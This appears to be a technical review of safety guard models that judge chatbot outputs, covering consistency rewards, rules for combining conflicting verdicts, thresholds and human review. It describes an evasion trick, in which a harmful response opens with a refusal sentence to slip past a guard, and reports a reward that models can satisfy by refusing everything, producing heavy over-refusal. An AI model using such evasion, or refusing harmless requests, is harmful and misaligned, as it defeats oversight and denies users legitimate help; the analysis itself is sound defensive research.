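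Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered on the MultiJail benchmark from 15.46% to 1.63%, averaged across languages. This may be partly because every training prompt was a harmful request, so a model could earn the full reward by thinking safely and refusing every time.

A control experiment shows the danger of that solution. ACTR updates only a small set of parameters, chosen because they seemed to carry safety information from the thought to the response. When the researchers used the same reward to update randomly chosen parameters instead, the model answered 1.90% of the harmful requests, nearly as few as with ACTR. But it also refused 52.0% of harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 4.4% before training and 6.4% with ACTR, so the same reward can lead to either outcome depending on which parameters are updated.

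Zhang and colleagues say that their reward for agreement doesn't replace a reward for safety. They avoided rewarding only safe responses because that could make the model refuse harmless requests. This is a reasonable concern for a chatbot trained without labels, but the control shows that rewarding agreement doesn't prevent such refusals either. A safety judge usually has labelled training data, so its designer can reward correct verdicts on both harmful and harmless texts.

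### Combining agreement with correctness

GuardAdvisor, the guard described in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, is trained with a reward that requires a correct label and an explanation that agrees with it. Its developers found that a reward based on matching keywords let the model score highly when it labelled a prompt "harmful" but explained that the prompt was harmless. They replaced keyword matching with a language model that checks that the output contains exactly one valid label, that the label is correct, and that the explanation agrees with both the label and a reference explanation. The reward is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

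Other guards are rewarded only for the label. *RSafe* (2025) describes one that writes its reasoning first but receives no training signal for the reasoning's content. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an experiment with a "safety consistency reward" which, despite its name, rewards the model for predicting the correct label. The released model doesn't use this reward, because its developers chose supervised training alone to keep the system fast and simple.

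The table shows how each kind of reward would treat four possible reports on the debt threat. It leaves out any extra reward for correct formatting.

| Report | Agreement only, as in ACTR | Correct label only, as in *RSafe* | Both, as in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, reason describes a threat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe, reason describes a friendly reminder | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe, reason describes a threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
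| Safe, reason describes a friendly reminder | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined reward goes only to reports that are both correct and coherent, but it can provide less information on difficult texts. Suppose a guard produces eight reports, five with the wrong label and three with the right label but a contradictory reason. All eight get a reward of 0, so the guard learns nothing from them. A reward for the label alone would have reinforced the three correct labels, along with their contradictory reasons.

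GuardAdvisor's test results also combine label accuracy with consistency. The guard returned both a correct label and a consistent explanation for 95.08% of harmless prompts and 85.95% of harmful ones, but these figures don't separate contradictions from wrong labels.

Partial rewards avoid the shortage of information but don't specifically discourage contradictions. *GSPR* (2025) describes a guard that receives separate rewards for the correct safety label and the correct category, with adjustable weights. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the contradictory report "safe, violence" would earn 0.4 on the debt threat for its correct category, while "safe, no category" would earn nothing. A designer could also discourage contradictions by adding a small reward for agreement between the two fields, given only when the label is correct. "Safe, no category" would then still earn nothing on a violent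 text.

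## Proofs and tests of rules for combining conflicting verdicts

A judge trained to avoid contradictions still produces some, and several judges used together will give conflicting verdicts even if each one is coherent. Either way, software has to turn the conflict into one decision. Mathematical proofs settle some questions about how to do this, and a few developers have tested their own rules on benchmarks.

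### The nearest coherent probabilities

Suppose a flag head gives a text a 0.3 probability of being unsafe, and a category head gives it a 0.7 probability of being violent. If every violent text is unsafe, the flag's probability shouldn't be lower than the category's. Projection replaces the two numbers with the nearest pair that obeys this rule, measured by the sum of squared changes. Here, both become 0.5.

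Under the rule, a text can be unsafe and violent, unsafe but not violent, or neither. For each of these three cases, the table gives the sum of the flag's squared error and the category's. It also covers two other repairs, raising the flag to 0.7 (as the maximum layer does) and lowering the category to 0.3.

| Truth | Original (0.3, 0.7) | Projected (0.5, 0.5) | Flag raised (0.7, 0.7) | Category lowered (0.3, 0.3) |
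|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, violent | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe, not violent | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Safe, not violent | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Projection lowers the error in all three cases. Raising the flag or lowering the category does much better in one case but worse than the original in another, so choosing either one means guessing which head is right.

Geometry shows why projection always lowers the squared error. With the flag's probability on one axis and the category's on the other, the three permitted cases are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent pairs are the points in it. The squared error in each case is the squared distance to that case's corner. The original pair lies outside the triangle, and projection moves it to the nearest point of the triangle. At that point, the line back to the original pair makes an angle of at least 90 degrees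 with the line to any corner. By Pythagoras's theorem, the move therefore lowers the squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that, for any finite number of yes/no outputs and any "proper" penalty, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible case. It also proves that a coherent set has no alternative that does at least as well in every case. A penalty is proper if people minimise the penalty they expect by reporting the probability they actually believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error isn't, because someone who believes 0.6 can lower the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65.

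In the theorem, the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each output. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the same conclusion under weaker conditions. The choice of penalty affects which coherent pair is nearest. For a flag at 0.3 and a category at 0.9, squared error moves both to 0.6, while the logarithmic penalty used in cross-entropy moves both to 0.66.

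All of this assumes that the consistency rule has no exceptions. If the policy permits violent fiction, a murder scene can be both violent and safe. Projection would then raise the squared error from 0.18 to 0.50.

### Why the operator still has to choose a threshold

The guarantee covers only the total error, so the flag's own error can rise. On a harmless text, projection lowers the category's squared error from 0.49 to 0.25 but raises the flag's from 0.09 to 0.25. An operator who flags every text scoring 0.4 or above would pass this one before projection but wrongly flag it afterwards.

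The theorem also allows several repairs. Any shared value from 0.47 to 0.53 has a lower error than the original pair in all three cases. If the operator weights the flag's squared error three times as heavily as the category's, the nearest pair becomes 0.4 and 0.4, which also lowers the weighted error in every case. An operator could give more weight to the more coherent judge, but this helps only if coherent judges are also more accurate.

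Whatever the repair, the decision depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that a text is unsafe, M the cost of missing a harmful text and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which gives the threshold:

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the operator should flag the text whether the flag's probability is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the flag's probability after projection, so projection gives no reason to prefer either decision.

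### Three coherent judges and a contradictory majority

Many judges return yes or no rather than a probability, and operators often combine their verdicts by majority vote. Suppose a policy makes an exchange unsafe if and only if the request is harmful and the response complies with it. A user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the chatbot describes the general method but leaves out the details. Judge A labels the request harmful (from a thief) and the response a refusal. Judge B labels the request harmless (from a locked-out driver) and the response compliant. Judge C labels the request harmful (from a thief) and the response compliant.

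| | Request harmful? | Response complies? | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judges who each obey the policy can still produce majority verdicts that break it when they vote on each question separately. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and illustrate it with a court that must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it and whether the defendant is liable. With a third premise, the judges can even reject the conclusion unanimously while a majority accepts each premise. In List and Pettit's workplace example, all three employees reject a pay sacrifice, although each of the three conditions for accepting it has a majority. Similarly, three safety judges could all return "safe" while a majority accepts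 each condition for "unsafe".

List and Pettit prove that no rule, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and coherent group verdicts if it accepts every combination of coherent reports, treats all judges alike, and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

The table proves this for three judges. A rule of this kind can use only the number of yes votes, and "the request is harmful", "the response complies" and "these are not both true" each have two, the last from judges A and B. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which can't be true together. If two votes aren't enough, the group rejects "these are not both true", so it has to accept that the first two statements are both true while also rejecting each of them.

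*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma disappears if the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. The majority then always agrees with the middle judge, whose report is coherent. Judges that differ only in how strict they are could fit this pattern. Judges A, B and C don't, because no order separates the votes on all three questions.

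### Premises, conclusions or the nearest coherent report

An operator can avoid the contradiction by taking votes only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from the results, which labels the car exchange unsafe. A vote only on the conclusion labels it safe, but doesn't establish whether the request was harmless or whether the chatbot refused it.

A distance-based rule instead chooses the coherent report that requires the fewest changes to the judges' verdicts. Such rules come from belief merging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes belief merging as combining information from independent and equally reliable sources. Safety judges are often not independent, since they tend to make errors on the same items.

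In the car example, the rule produces a three-way tie, because adopting any one judge's report requires four changes to the others' verdicts. (Answering "no" to everything requires five.) With three judges and these two premises, the majorities contradict each other only when the three reports are those in the table, whichever judge gives each one, so the rule ties in every such case.

Weights can break the tie. The rule returns "unsafe", like premise voting, if changing a conclusion counts for less than changing a premise, and "safe", like conclusion voting, if it counts for more. *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2011) places all these methods in one family, in which each rule assigns points to the possible verdicts and selects the coherent report with the most points. Software could therefore switch between them by changing the points.

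The choice affects accuracy. In this illustrative calculation, each of three judges answers a given premise correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and derives a conclusion from its own answers.

| Truth | Final verdict right, premise voting | Final verdict right, conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, response complies: unsafe | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one premise true: safe | 90.7% | 93.1% |
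| Neither premise true: safe | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Premise voting catches more unsafe exchanges than conclusion voting but raises more false alarms. If chatbots answer every harmless request and refuse some harmful ones, exactly one premise is true in every safe exchange. In that case, premise voting is more accurate overall when more than 20% of exchanges are unsafe, and less accurate below that share. Unsafe exchanges are usually much rarer than 20%, but missing one may do more harm than a false alarm.

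Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) find that, given certain requirements for an adequate procedure, premise voting tracks the truth better than any alternative, although it isn't always easy to apply. The calculation shows that this finding doesn't guarantee the most accurate final flag in every setting. Premise voting also provides reasons for its verdict, which is useful to an operator who needs an audit trail.

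In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) compare distance-based rules with Bayesian analysis, which combines the votes with the judges' accuracy and how common each case is. They consider the Bayesian method optimal in theory but note that distance-based rules need fewer assumptions and are easier to apply.

In the car example, the extra information can change the decision. With judges that are right 80% of the time, two yes votes and one no multiply the odds that a premise is true by four. If all four combinations of the premises are equally likely beforehand, the exchange is unsafe with probability 64%. If instead 5% of exchanges are unsafe, 45% are harmful requests that the chatbot refuses, and 50% are harmless requests that it answers, the same votes make that probability only 17%. An operator who considers misses and false alarms equally bad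 would flag the exchange in the first setting and pass it in the second, while one who considers misses nine times as bad would flag it in both.

### GLiGuard's override rules

Zaratiana and colleagues tested override rules on GLiGuard, the small guard that classifies harm categories and jailbreak strategies alongside its safe/unsafe flag. They compared the flag alone with rules that mark a prompt unsafe if either the flag or another output indicates harm. The table shows F1 on five prompt benchmarks.

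| Prompt is unsafe if | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is unsafe | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Flag is unsafe or a harm category applies | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Flag is unsafe or a jailbreak strategy applies | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

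Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the harm-category rule because it had the highest average, but that average depends heavily on which benchmarks they included. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench consist of harmful prompts, so a rule that only adds unsafe verdicts can't cause a false alarm on them. On the three benchmarks that also contain harmless prompts, average F1 fell from 82.0 with the flag alone to 80.6 with the harm-category rule. An operator whose users mostly send harmless messages might do better with the flag alone.

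The largest loss, 4 points, was on OpenAI's dataset, whose labels are more permissive than those of Aegis. The judge's category output may correctly indicate that a text mentions violence, even though the dataset's policy allows the text. In that case, the override applies a stricter policy rather than correcting a mistake.

For responses, the harm-category rule did not change average F1, which stayed at 82.7. F1 rose by 2.1 points on HarmBench and fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three benchmarks. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rules using the same benchmarks on which they reported results, which tends to overstate the chosen rule's benefit. With an average gain of 0.7 points for prompts and none for responses, the test gives little reason to expect an improvement on new data.

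How GLiGuard learned its categories may limit the gains. Its safe/unsafe labels came from an existing human-annotated dataset. GPT-4.1 then assigned categories to the unsafe texts, and every safe text was labeled "benign". Any text the annotators wrongly marked safe therefore also got the wrong category, so the category output can't be expected to correct mistakes that come from the labels.

The override can mark a text unsafe even when every harm category has a probability below 0.5. Each category has its own probability, and the software normally returns every category that scores at least 0.5. If none does, it returns the one with the highest score. Suppose "violence" scores 0.35, "benign" 0.30 and everything else lower. The software returns "violence", and the override then marks the text unsafe. An operator could avoid this by letting a category override the flag only if it reaches the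 threshold.

GLiGuard can assign a category on weak evidence. In Zaratiana and colleagues' examples of false alarms, it assigned "Her email inbox." to privacy violation and "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" to hate and discrimination. They don't report whether the flag was also unsafe in these cases, so the override may not have caused the false alarms.

### Does a refusal make a response safe?

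GLiGuard has another override that sets the final verdict to "safe" if the model classifies a response as a refusal. This override can only remove unsafe verdicts, so it can lower recall but never raise it. Zaratiana and colleagues write that their overrides contribute to recall without reducing it, but this is true only of the overrides that add unsafe verdicts. They tested the harm and jailbreak overrides but not the refusal override.

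*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which scores a response token by token, follows a different policy. It treats a refusal as safe, but if a response refuses and then gives a harmful procedure, it treats the response as unsafe from the point where the procedure begins. Once the guard has flagged a response, later text cannot reverse the verdict.

The two policies conflict on the earlier example of a chatbot that declines to help with a burglary and then explains where burglars start. If GLiGuard labels the response "refusal", the override clears it even when the flag and a harm category both indicate harm. If the label is "compliance", the override doesn't apply. The rule is sound only if GLiGuard never assigns "refusal" to a response that goes on to help. GLiGuard's documentation doesn't state which override takes precedence when a response has both a harm category and a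 refusal label.

In Lenin and colleagues' main training set of 478,532 responses, 7.0% mixed refusal with compliance. But only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe responses (2.2%) contained any safe text before the harm began. Even if all of those opened with a refusal, the override would have wrongly cleared at most 2.2% of unsafe responses by mistaking an opening refusal for a complete one. Lenin and colleagues generated most of these responses for training, so the share in real traffic could differ.

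An attacker can make such responses much more common by asking the chatbot to apologise before it answers. Lenin and colleagues report that a harmful response could evade an earlier HaloGuard model by opening with a single refusal sentence. They countered the attack by training on unsafe responses that refuse and then comply. A refusal override risks building the same weakness into the software.

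Some correction for refusals would still be useful, because guards often flag a harmless response just because the prompt sounds dangerous. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of responses, each with one harmful and one safe answer to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which suggests that its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt.

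Their solution was to train a copy of the guard on matched pairs and average its parameters with the original's. False alarms on six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912, and average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. In an earlier attempt, they had relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful ones, which halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points. This shows the danger of correcting only towards "safe", although the experiment concerned training rather than an override.

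A more cautious override would mark a refusal as safe only if no harm category applied, and would send a response labelled both "refusal" and "violence" for review. This would still reduce false alarms caused by the prompt, provided the harm categories describe the response itself.

### Majority votes between judges with different policies

A majority vote on the safe/unsafe flag alone can't produce a discursive dilemma, because there is only one question. It can still give misleading results if the judges cover different harms. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested chatbots that look up documents before answering, and counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma) flagged it. The table shows, for some of the harms, the share of responses that each guard flagged.

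| Harm | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 0.2% | 14.8% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 0.8% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 4.2% | 24.0% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Assault | 26.0% | 8.2% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 33.0% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| All harms | 16.9% | 14.1% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

ShieldGemma checks four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. Fraud is not among them, and ShieldGemma flagged almost no responses about it. In practice, a response about fraud therefore needed flags from both Llama Guard and WildGuard to count as unsafe under the two-out-of-three vote.

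The operator could fix this by letting a guard abstain on harms its policy doesn't cover. With two guards left, the operator would have to decide whether one flag is enough, which again depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had people check the labels for whether responses were accurate and whether they were refusals, but not the safety verdicts. Their results therefore show how the vote differs from each guard, but not whether it is more accurate.

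### Mapping twelve combinations to five levels of risk

SafeAtlas-VL, the dataset behind SafeAtlas Guard, keeps more information about disagreements between guards than a majority vote does. Wang and colleagues ran three guards to label requests and responses: Qwen3Guard, which returns safe, controversial or unsafe, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, which return safe or unsafe. Their outputs can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways.

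Wang and colleagues ordered the combinations by running the guards on data from two other datasets with existing safe/unsafe labels and measuring how often each combination occurred with an unsafe label. They grouped combinations with similar rates into five levels, reserving the lowest and highest for unanimous verdicts.

| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
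| 1. Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| 2. Safe leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| 3. Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| 4. Unsafe leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| 5. Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Wang and colleagues cite the steady rise as support for the ordering. But they used the same data to form the groups and to calculate these rates, so some of the rise is a result of how the groups were formed. New data would be a stronger test. The percentages also depend on how common harm is in the calibration data, so an operator with mostly harmless traffic should expect lower rates at every level.

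Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of items, choosing the riskier one or declaring a tie, and mostly agreed with the dataset's risk order. When the items were one level apart, the annotators agreed with the dataset's order 61.8% of the time, declared a tie 22.4% of the time and reversed the order 15.8% of the time. When the items were at least two levels apart, the figures were 80.2%, 14.0% and 5.8%. When the items were at the same level, the annotators declared a tie 67.6% of the time.

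Exact levels are less reliable than the order. In the 600-item study mentioned earlier, the dataset's labels matched people's most common answer only about half the time, but came within one level of it 83.8% of the time.

A majority vote would reduce the five levels to two groups and treat a 2–1 vote like a unanimous one. With five levels, an operator can set the threshold according to how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, so the operator should flag requests from level 2 upwards. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the operator should flag a level-3 request but pass a level-3 response.

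Some of the disagreements aren't contradictions, because Qwen3Guard receives only text while the other two guards also receive the image. If a user attaches a photo of a pipe bomb and asks "How do I make one of these?", "safe" could be a reasonable verdict on the words alone even though "unsafe" is the correct verdict on the whole request. A majority vote would give Qwen3Guard's verdict the same weight as the others, whereas the calibrated mapping can learn how much weight to give it in each combination of verdicts.

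Wang and colleagues argue that majority voting makes boundary cases ambiguous, but they didn't test this claim. The two-level version of their guard averaged about 10 F1 points less than the five-level version, but it trained only on the unanimous items. The difference could therefore come from the five-level version's harder training examples rather than from its five levels. A fair test would train both versions on the same items, with the disputed ones labelled by majority vote for the two-level version and by level for the five-level version.

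Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark could account for much of SafeAtlas Guard's average lead of 4.4 points over other guards. Wang and colleagues did this for SafeAtlas Guard but used the built-in decisions of most of the other guards. Lenin and colleagues found that separate thresholds raised their own guard's average F1 by about three points. They used a single threshold rule because the operators of a deployed guard can't know which benchmark its traffic resembles.

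### Sending conflicts to human reviewers

Software can send a conflict to a person instead of resolving it automatically. Lenin and colleagues let the application choose whether to stop a response, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it for review. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend using several judges along with human oversight. Neither study measures how much human review would improve accuracy.

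An operator can use SafeAtlas-VL's calibration rates to identify which conflicts would be most worth reviewing. Without review, the operator's best option at each level is to pass everything or flag everything, whichever has the lower expected loss. The table gives that loss per 100 requests, counting one false alarm as 1.

| Level | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe core | 2.7 (pass) | 24.3 (pass) |
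| 2. Safe leaning, disputed | 21.1 (pass) | 78.9 (flag) |
| 3. Boundary, uncertain | 44.2 (flag) | 44.2 (flag) |
| 4. Unsafe leaning, disputed | 15.3 (flag) | 15.3 (flag) |
| 5. Unsafe core | 3.5 (flag) | 3.5 (flag) |

If reviewers are always right, review is worthwhile wherever it costs less than the figure in the table. The most evenly split cases aren't always the best ones to review. Suppose reviewing 100 requests costs 30. If a miss and a wrongly blocked request cost the same, the operator should review only level 3. If a miss costs 9, the operator should review levels 2 and 3. Level 2 then offers the larger saving, because automatic flagging would block 78.9 harmless requests out of every 100.

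Reviewing every contradiction can take a lot of labor. At LionGuard 2's measured contradiction rate of 4.9%, a service that checks a million texts a day would send 49,000 to reviewers. At two minutes each, that is about 1,630 hours of work a day. But most of those contradictions were "unsafe, no category", which the operator can block automatically, though this causes some false alarms. The more dangerous combination, a safe flag with a harm category, occurred in 0.70% of texts and would take about 230 hours a day to review.

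Review may also take too long for a live conversation. The operator has to either show the text while it waits for review, which risks harm, or hold it back, which delays harmless answers. Lenin and colleagues advise delaying the output slightly if the operator can't accept any leak of the most severe content, because a guard that reads token by token catches harm only after some of it has appeared.

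Reviewers won't always find that a judge was wrong. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors on benchmarks and attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences between policies, with some errors having two causes. They were assessing their own model against their own policy, so the true share of model errors may be higher. Still, reviewers need to be able to report that the policy is unclear as well as choose between the verdicts.

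Developers who lack the resources to resolve conflicting labels in training data sometimes discard the affected examples. Lenin and colleagues leave a response out of the training loss if two judges disagree about where the harm begins. Wang and colleagues keep only the images on which two models agree. Discarding these examples avoids training on doubtful labels but also removes many borderline cases, which are the most important ones for training a guard.

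Reviewing only conflicts leaves some errors undetected. Among the texts in SafeAtlas-VL's calibration data that all three guards classified as safe, 2.7% of requests and 6.6% of responses had an unsafe label. To find such errors, an operator would also have to review a random sample of the texts on which the judges agree.

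## Whether contradictory outputs predict wrong verdicts

Sending contradictory reports to human reviewers saves work only if the flags in those reports are wrong more often than other flags. A contradiction proves that some verdict in the report is wrong, but the mistake may be in the category or the severity rather than the flag. Someone choosing between judges instead needs to know whether judges that produce contradictory reports more often are also less accurate.

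Contradictory outputs can predict which of a judge's verdicts are wrong without predicting which judge is wrong more often. Suppose 10% of judge A's reports and 1% of judge B's are contradictory, and each judge's flag is wrong in half of its contradictory reports. A contradiction from either judge is then a strong warning that the flag may be wrong. But if A's flag is wrong in 1% of its coherent reports and B's in 8%, A's flag is wrong on 5.9% of all texts and B's on 8.4%. B has fewer contradictions because its fields tend to be wrong together.

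### Estimating confidence from a judge's reasoning

The most detailed evidence on single reports comes from judges that check facts. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, tested whether the reasoning in one response reveals when its verdict is wrong. Their judge compares a machine-written text with a source document. It lists the text's claims, marks each one as verified, fabricated or not found, and returns yes or no. Software then extracts three main signals:

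- Alignment: the share of reasoning steps whose conclusion agrees with the verdict.
- Margin: the share of claims that fall on the majority side.
- Grounding: the share of quoted passages that appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

It also counts words, quotations, negations and hedges such as "however". A logistic regression turns these seven numbers into a probability that the verdict is right. This requires verdicts already labelled right or wrong, but no further calls to the judge.

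The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and the first four tasks come from a company's system for writing about job seekers.

| Task | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make claims about the job seeker? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
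| Are those claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the skills it mentions relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does it overpromise? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.371 | not tested | 0.717 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.523 | not tested | 0.737 |
| SciFact (biomedical claims) | 0.511 | not tested | 0.910 |

VERDI predicted wrong verdicts best where the judge had to match claims to a document. Token probabilities were useless for this on the three public datasets because the judge gave its answer a probability above 0.999 at least 99.4% of the time. Detecting overpromising is the task most like a safety judgment, since it depends on tone rather than matching facts. VERDI did slightly worse than guessing on that task, but the judge was right on 96% of the texts, so the score is based on only about 19 errors.

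Qi and colleagues also tested another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on three tasks. They sent 17% to 23% of its verdicts for review and caught 71% to 88% of its errors. Their figures imply that 42% to 69% of the verdicts sent for review were wrong. They used the cut-off that best separated right from wrong verdicts, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

These scores combine all the signals, so they don't show what contradictions contribute. Alignment, the signal closest to a contradiction, scored between 0.53 and 0.70 by itself. Adding it to simple counts of words, hedges, negations and quotations raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.751 on FEVER and from 0.629 to 0.645 on SummEval. On the company's data, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.740 for GPT-5.4-mini and fell from 0.843 to 0.834 for GPT-4.1-mini. Features unrelated to consistency can therefore provide most of VERDI's predictive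 power.

Alignment can also be low in a coherent report. In one worked example, the judge verifies two claims, finds a third fabricated and answers "no". Under its instructions, one fabricated claim is enough for a "no", so the report is consistent. But only one of the three steps supports "no", so the alignment is 0.33 by the definition, though the paper gives 0.67. A safety judge's report could be coherent and still have low alignment if it flagged a response containing nine harmless paragraphs and one bomb recipe. Low alignment often means mixed evidence, which makes a verdict harder to get right.

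Close agreement between a judge's reasoning and its verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts came with reasoning in which at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict.

### Hard texts can produce both contradictions and errors

Wang and colleagues, who built the guard model ConsisGuard, found a similar pattern in safety judging. They grouped texts by how well the guard's reasoning followed the policy and supported its verdict, and F1 was lower in the less consistent groups.

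Text difficulty could explain a correlation between contradictory outputs and wrong verdicts, even if neither directly affects the other. In the invented example below, each of 10,000 texts is either easy or hard. The flag is wrong on 2% of easy texts and 30% of hard ones, whether or not the report contradicts itself.

| Texts | Contradictory reports | Flag wrong | Coherent reports | Flag wrong |
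|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 2 (2%) | 7,900 | 158 (2%) |
| Hard | 400 | 120 (30%) | 1,600 | 480 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 122 (24%) | 9,500 | 638 (7%) |

Overall, the flag is wrong more than three times as often in contradictory reports as in consistent ones, but only because most contradictory reports concern hard texts. Reviewing the contradictory reports would therefore help an operator who has no other way to find hard texts, but not one who already sends hard texts to reviewers.

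Judges are less consistent when the answers are harder to compare. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, researchers asked thirteen models to compare six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were close in quality. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. On the safety questions alone, the rates were 10.0% and 26.8%. When two people judged the same pair in opposite orders, their verdicts also conflicted more often on hard pairs (33.2%) than on easy ones (14.5%).

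ConsisGuard's consistency scores also penalise incorrect reasoning, so some of their relationship with F1 comes from how the scores are defined.

The other possible explanation is that the low-consistency groups contain a smaller share of harmful texts, which would lower F1 even if the guard's error rates stayed the same. A guard that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half the texts are harmful and 0.63 if one in twenty is.

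### Using consistency to rank judges

The study of thirteen models also presents consistency as a way to compare judges without labels. Its researchers measured how often verdicts changed when they swapped the order of two answers, and how many verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking. They compared both measures with the models' error rates on two labelled benchmarks: a set of deliberately misleading answers from LLMBar, and 599 of the study's own questions for which RewardBench 2 supplies the preferred answer.

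Brocai and Becker argue that consistency is too noisy for this purpose. For each of six models, they measured how closely its rankings of 200 school texts and 200 student essays matched the rankings from human ratings. This gave twelve data points, one for each model on each set of texts.

The table gives the rank correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means more consistent judges did better. The intervals are approximate and treat every data point as independent.

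| Measure of consistency | Measure of quality | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict after a swap | Accuracy on LLMBar | 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| Few changes needed for a ranking | Accuracy on LLMBar | 0.79 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Same verdict after a swap | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Few changes needed for a ranking | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
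| Same verdict after a swap, all pairs | Match with human ranking | 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.86 |
| Same verdict after a swap, closest quarter | Match with human ranking | 0.25 | −0.38 to 0.72 |
| Same verdict after a swap, furthest quarter | Match with human ranking | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Few trios that don't fit a ranking | Match with human ranking | 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.88 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Brocai and Becker's correlation of 0.56 isn't statistically significant, but with only twelve data points the true correlation could easily be 0.80. Their models also varied less in quality, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The LLMBar comparison used consistency on the easy set, where the answers differ widely. Brocai and Becker also found a strong correlation for pairs that are far apart, and it was the only one of five that remained significant after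 correction for multiple tests.

They explain the difference with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text i a strength θ_i and makes the probability that it beats text j:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

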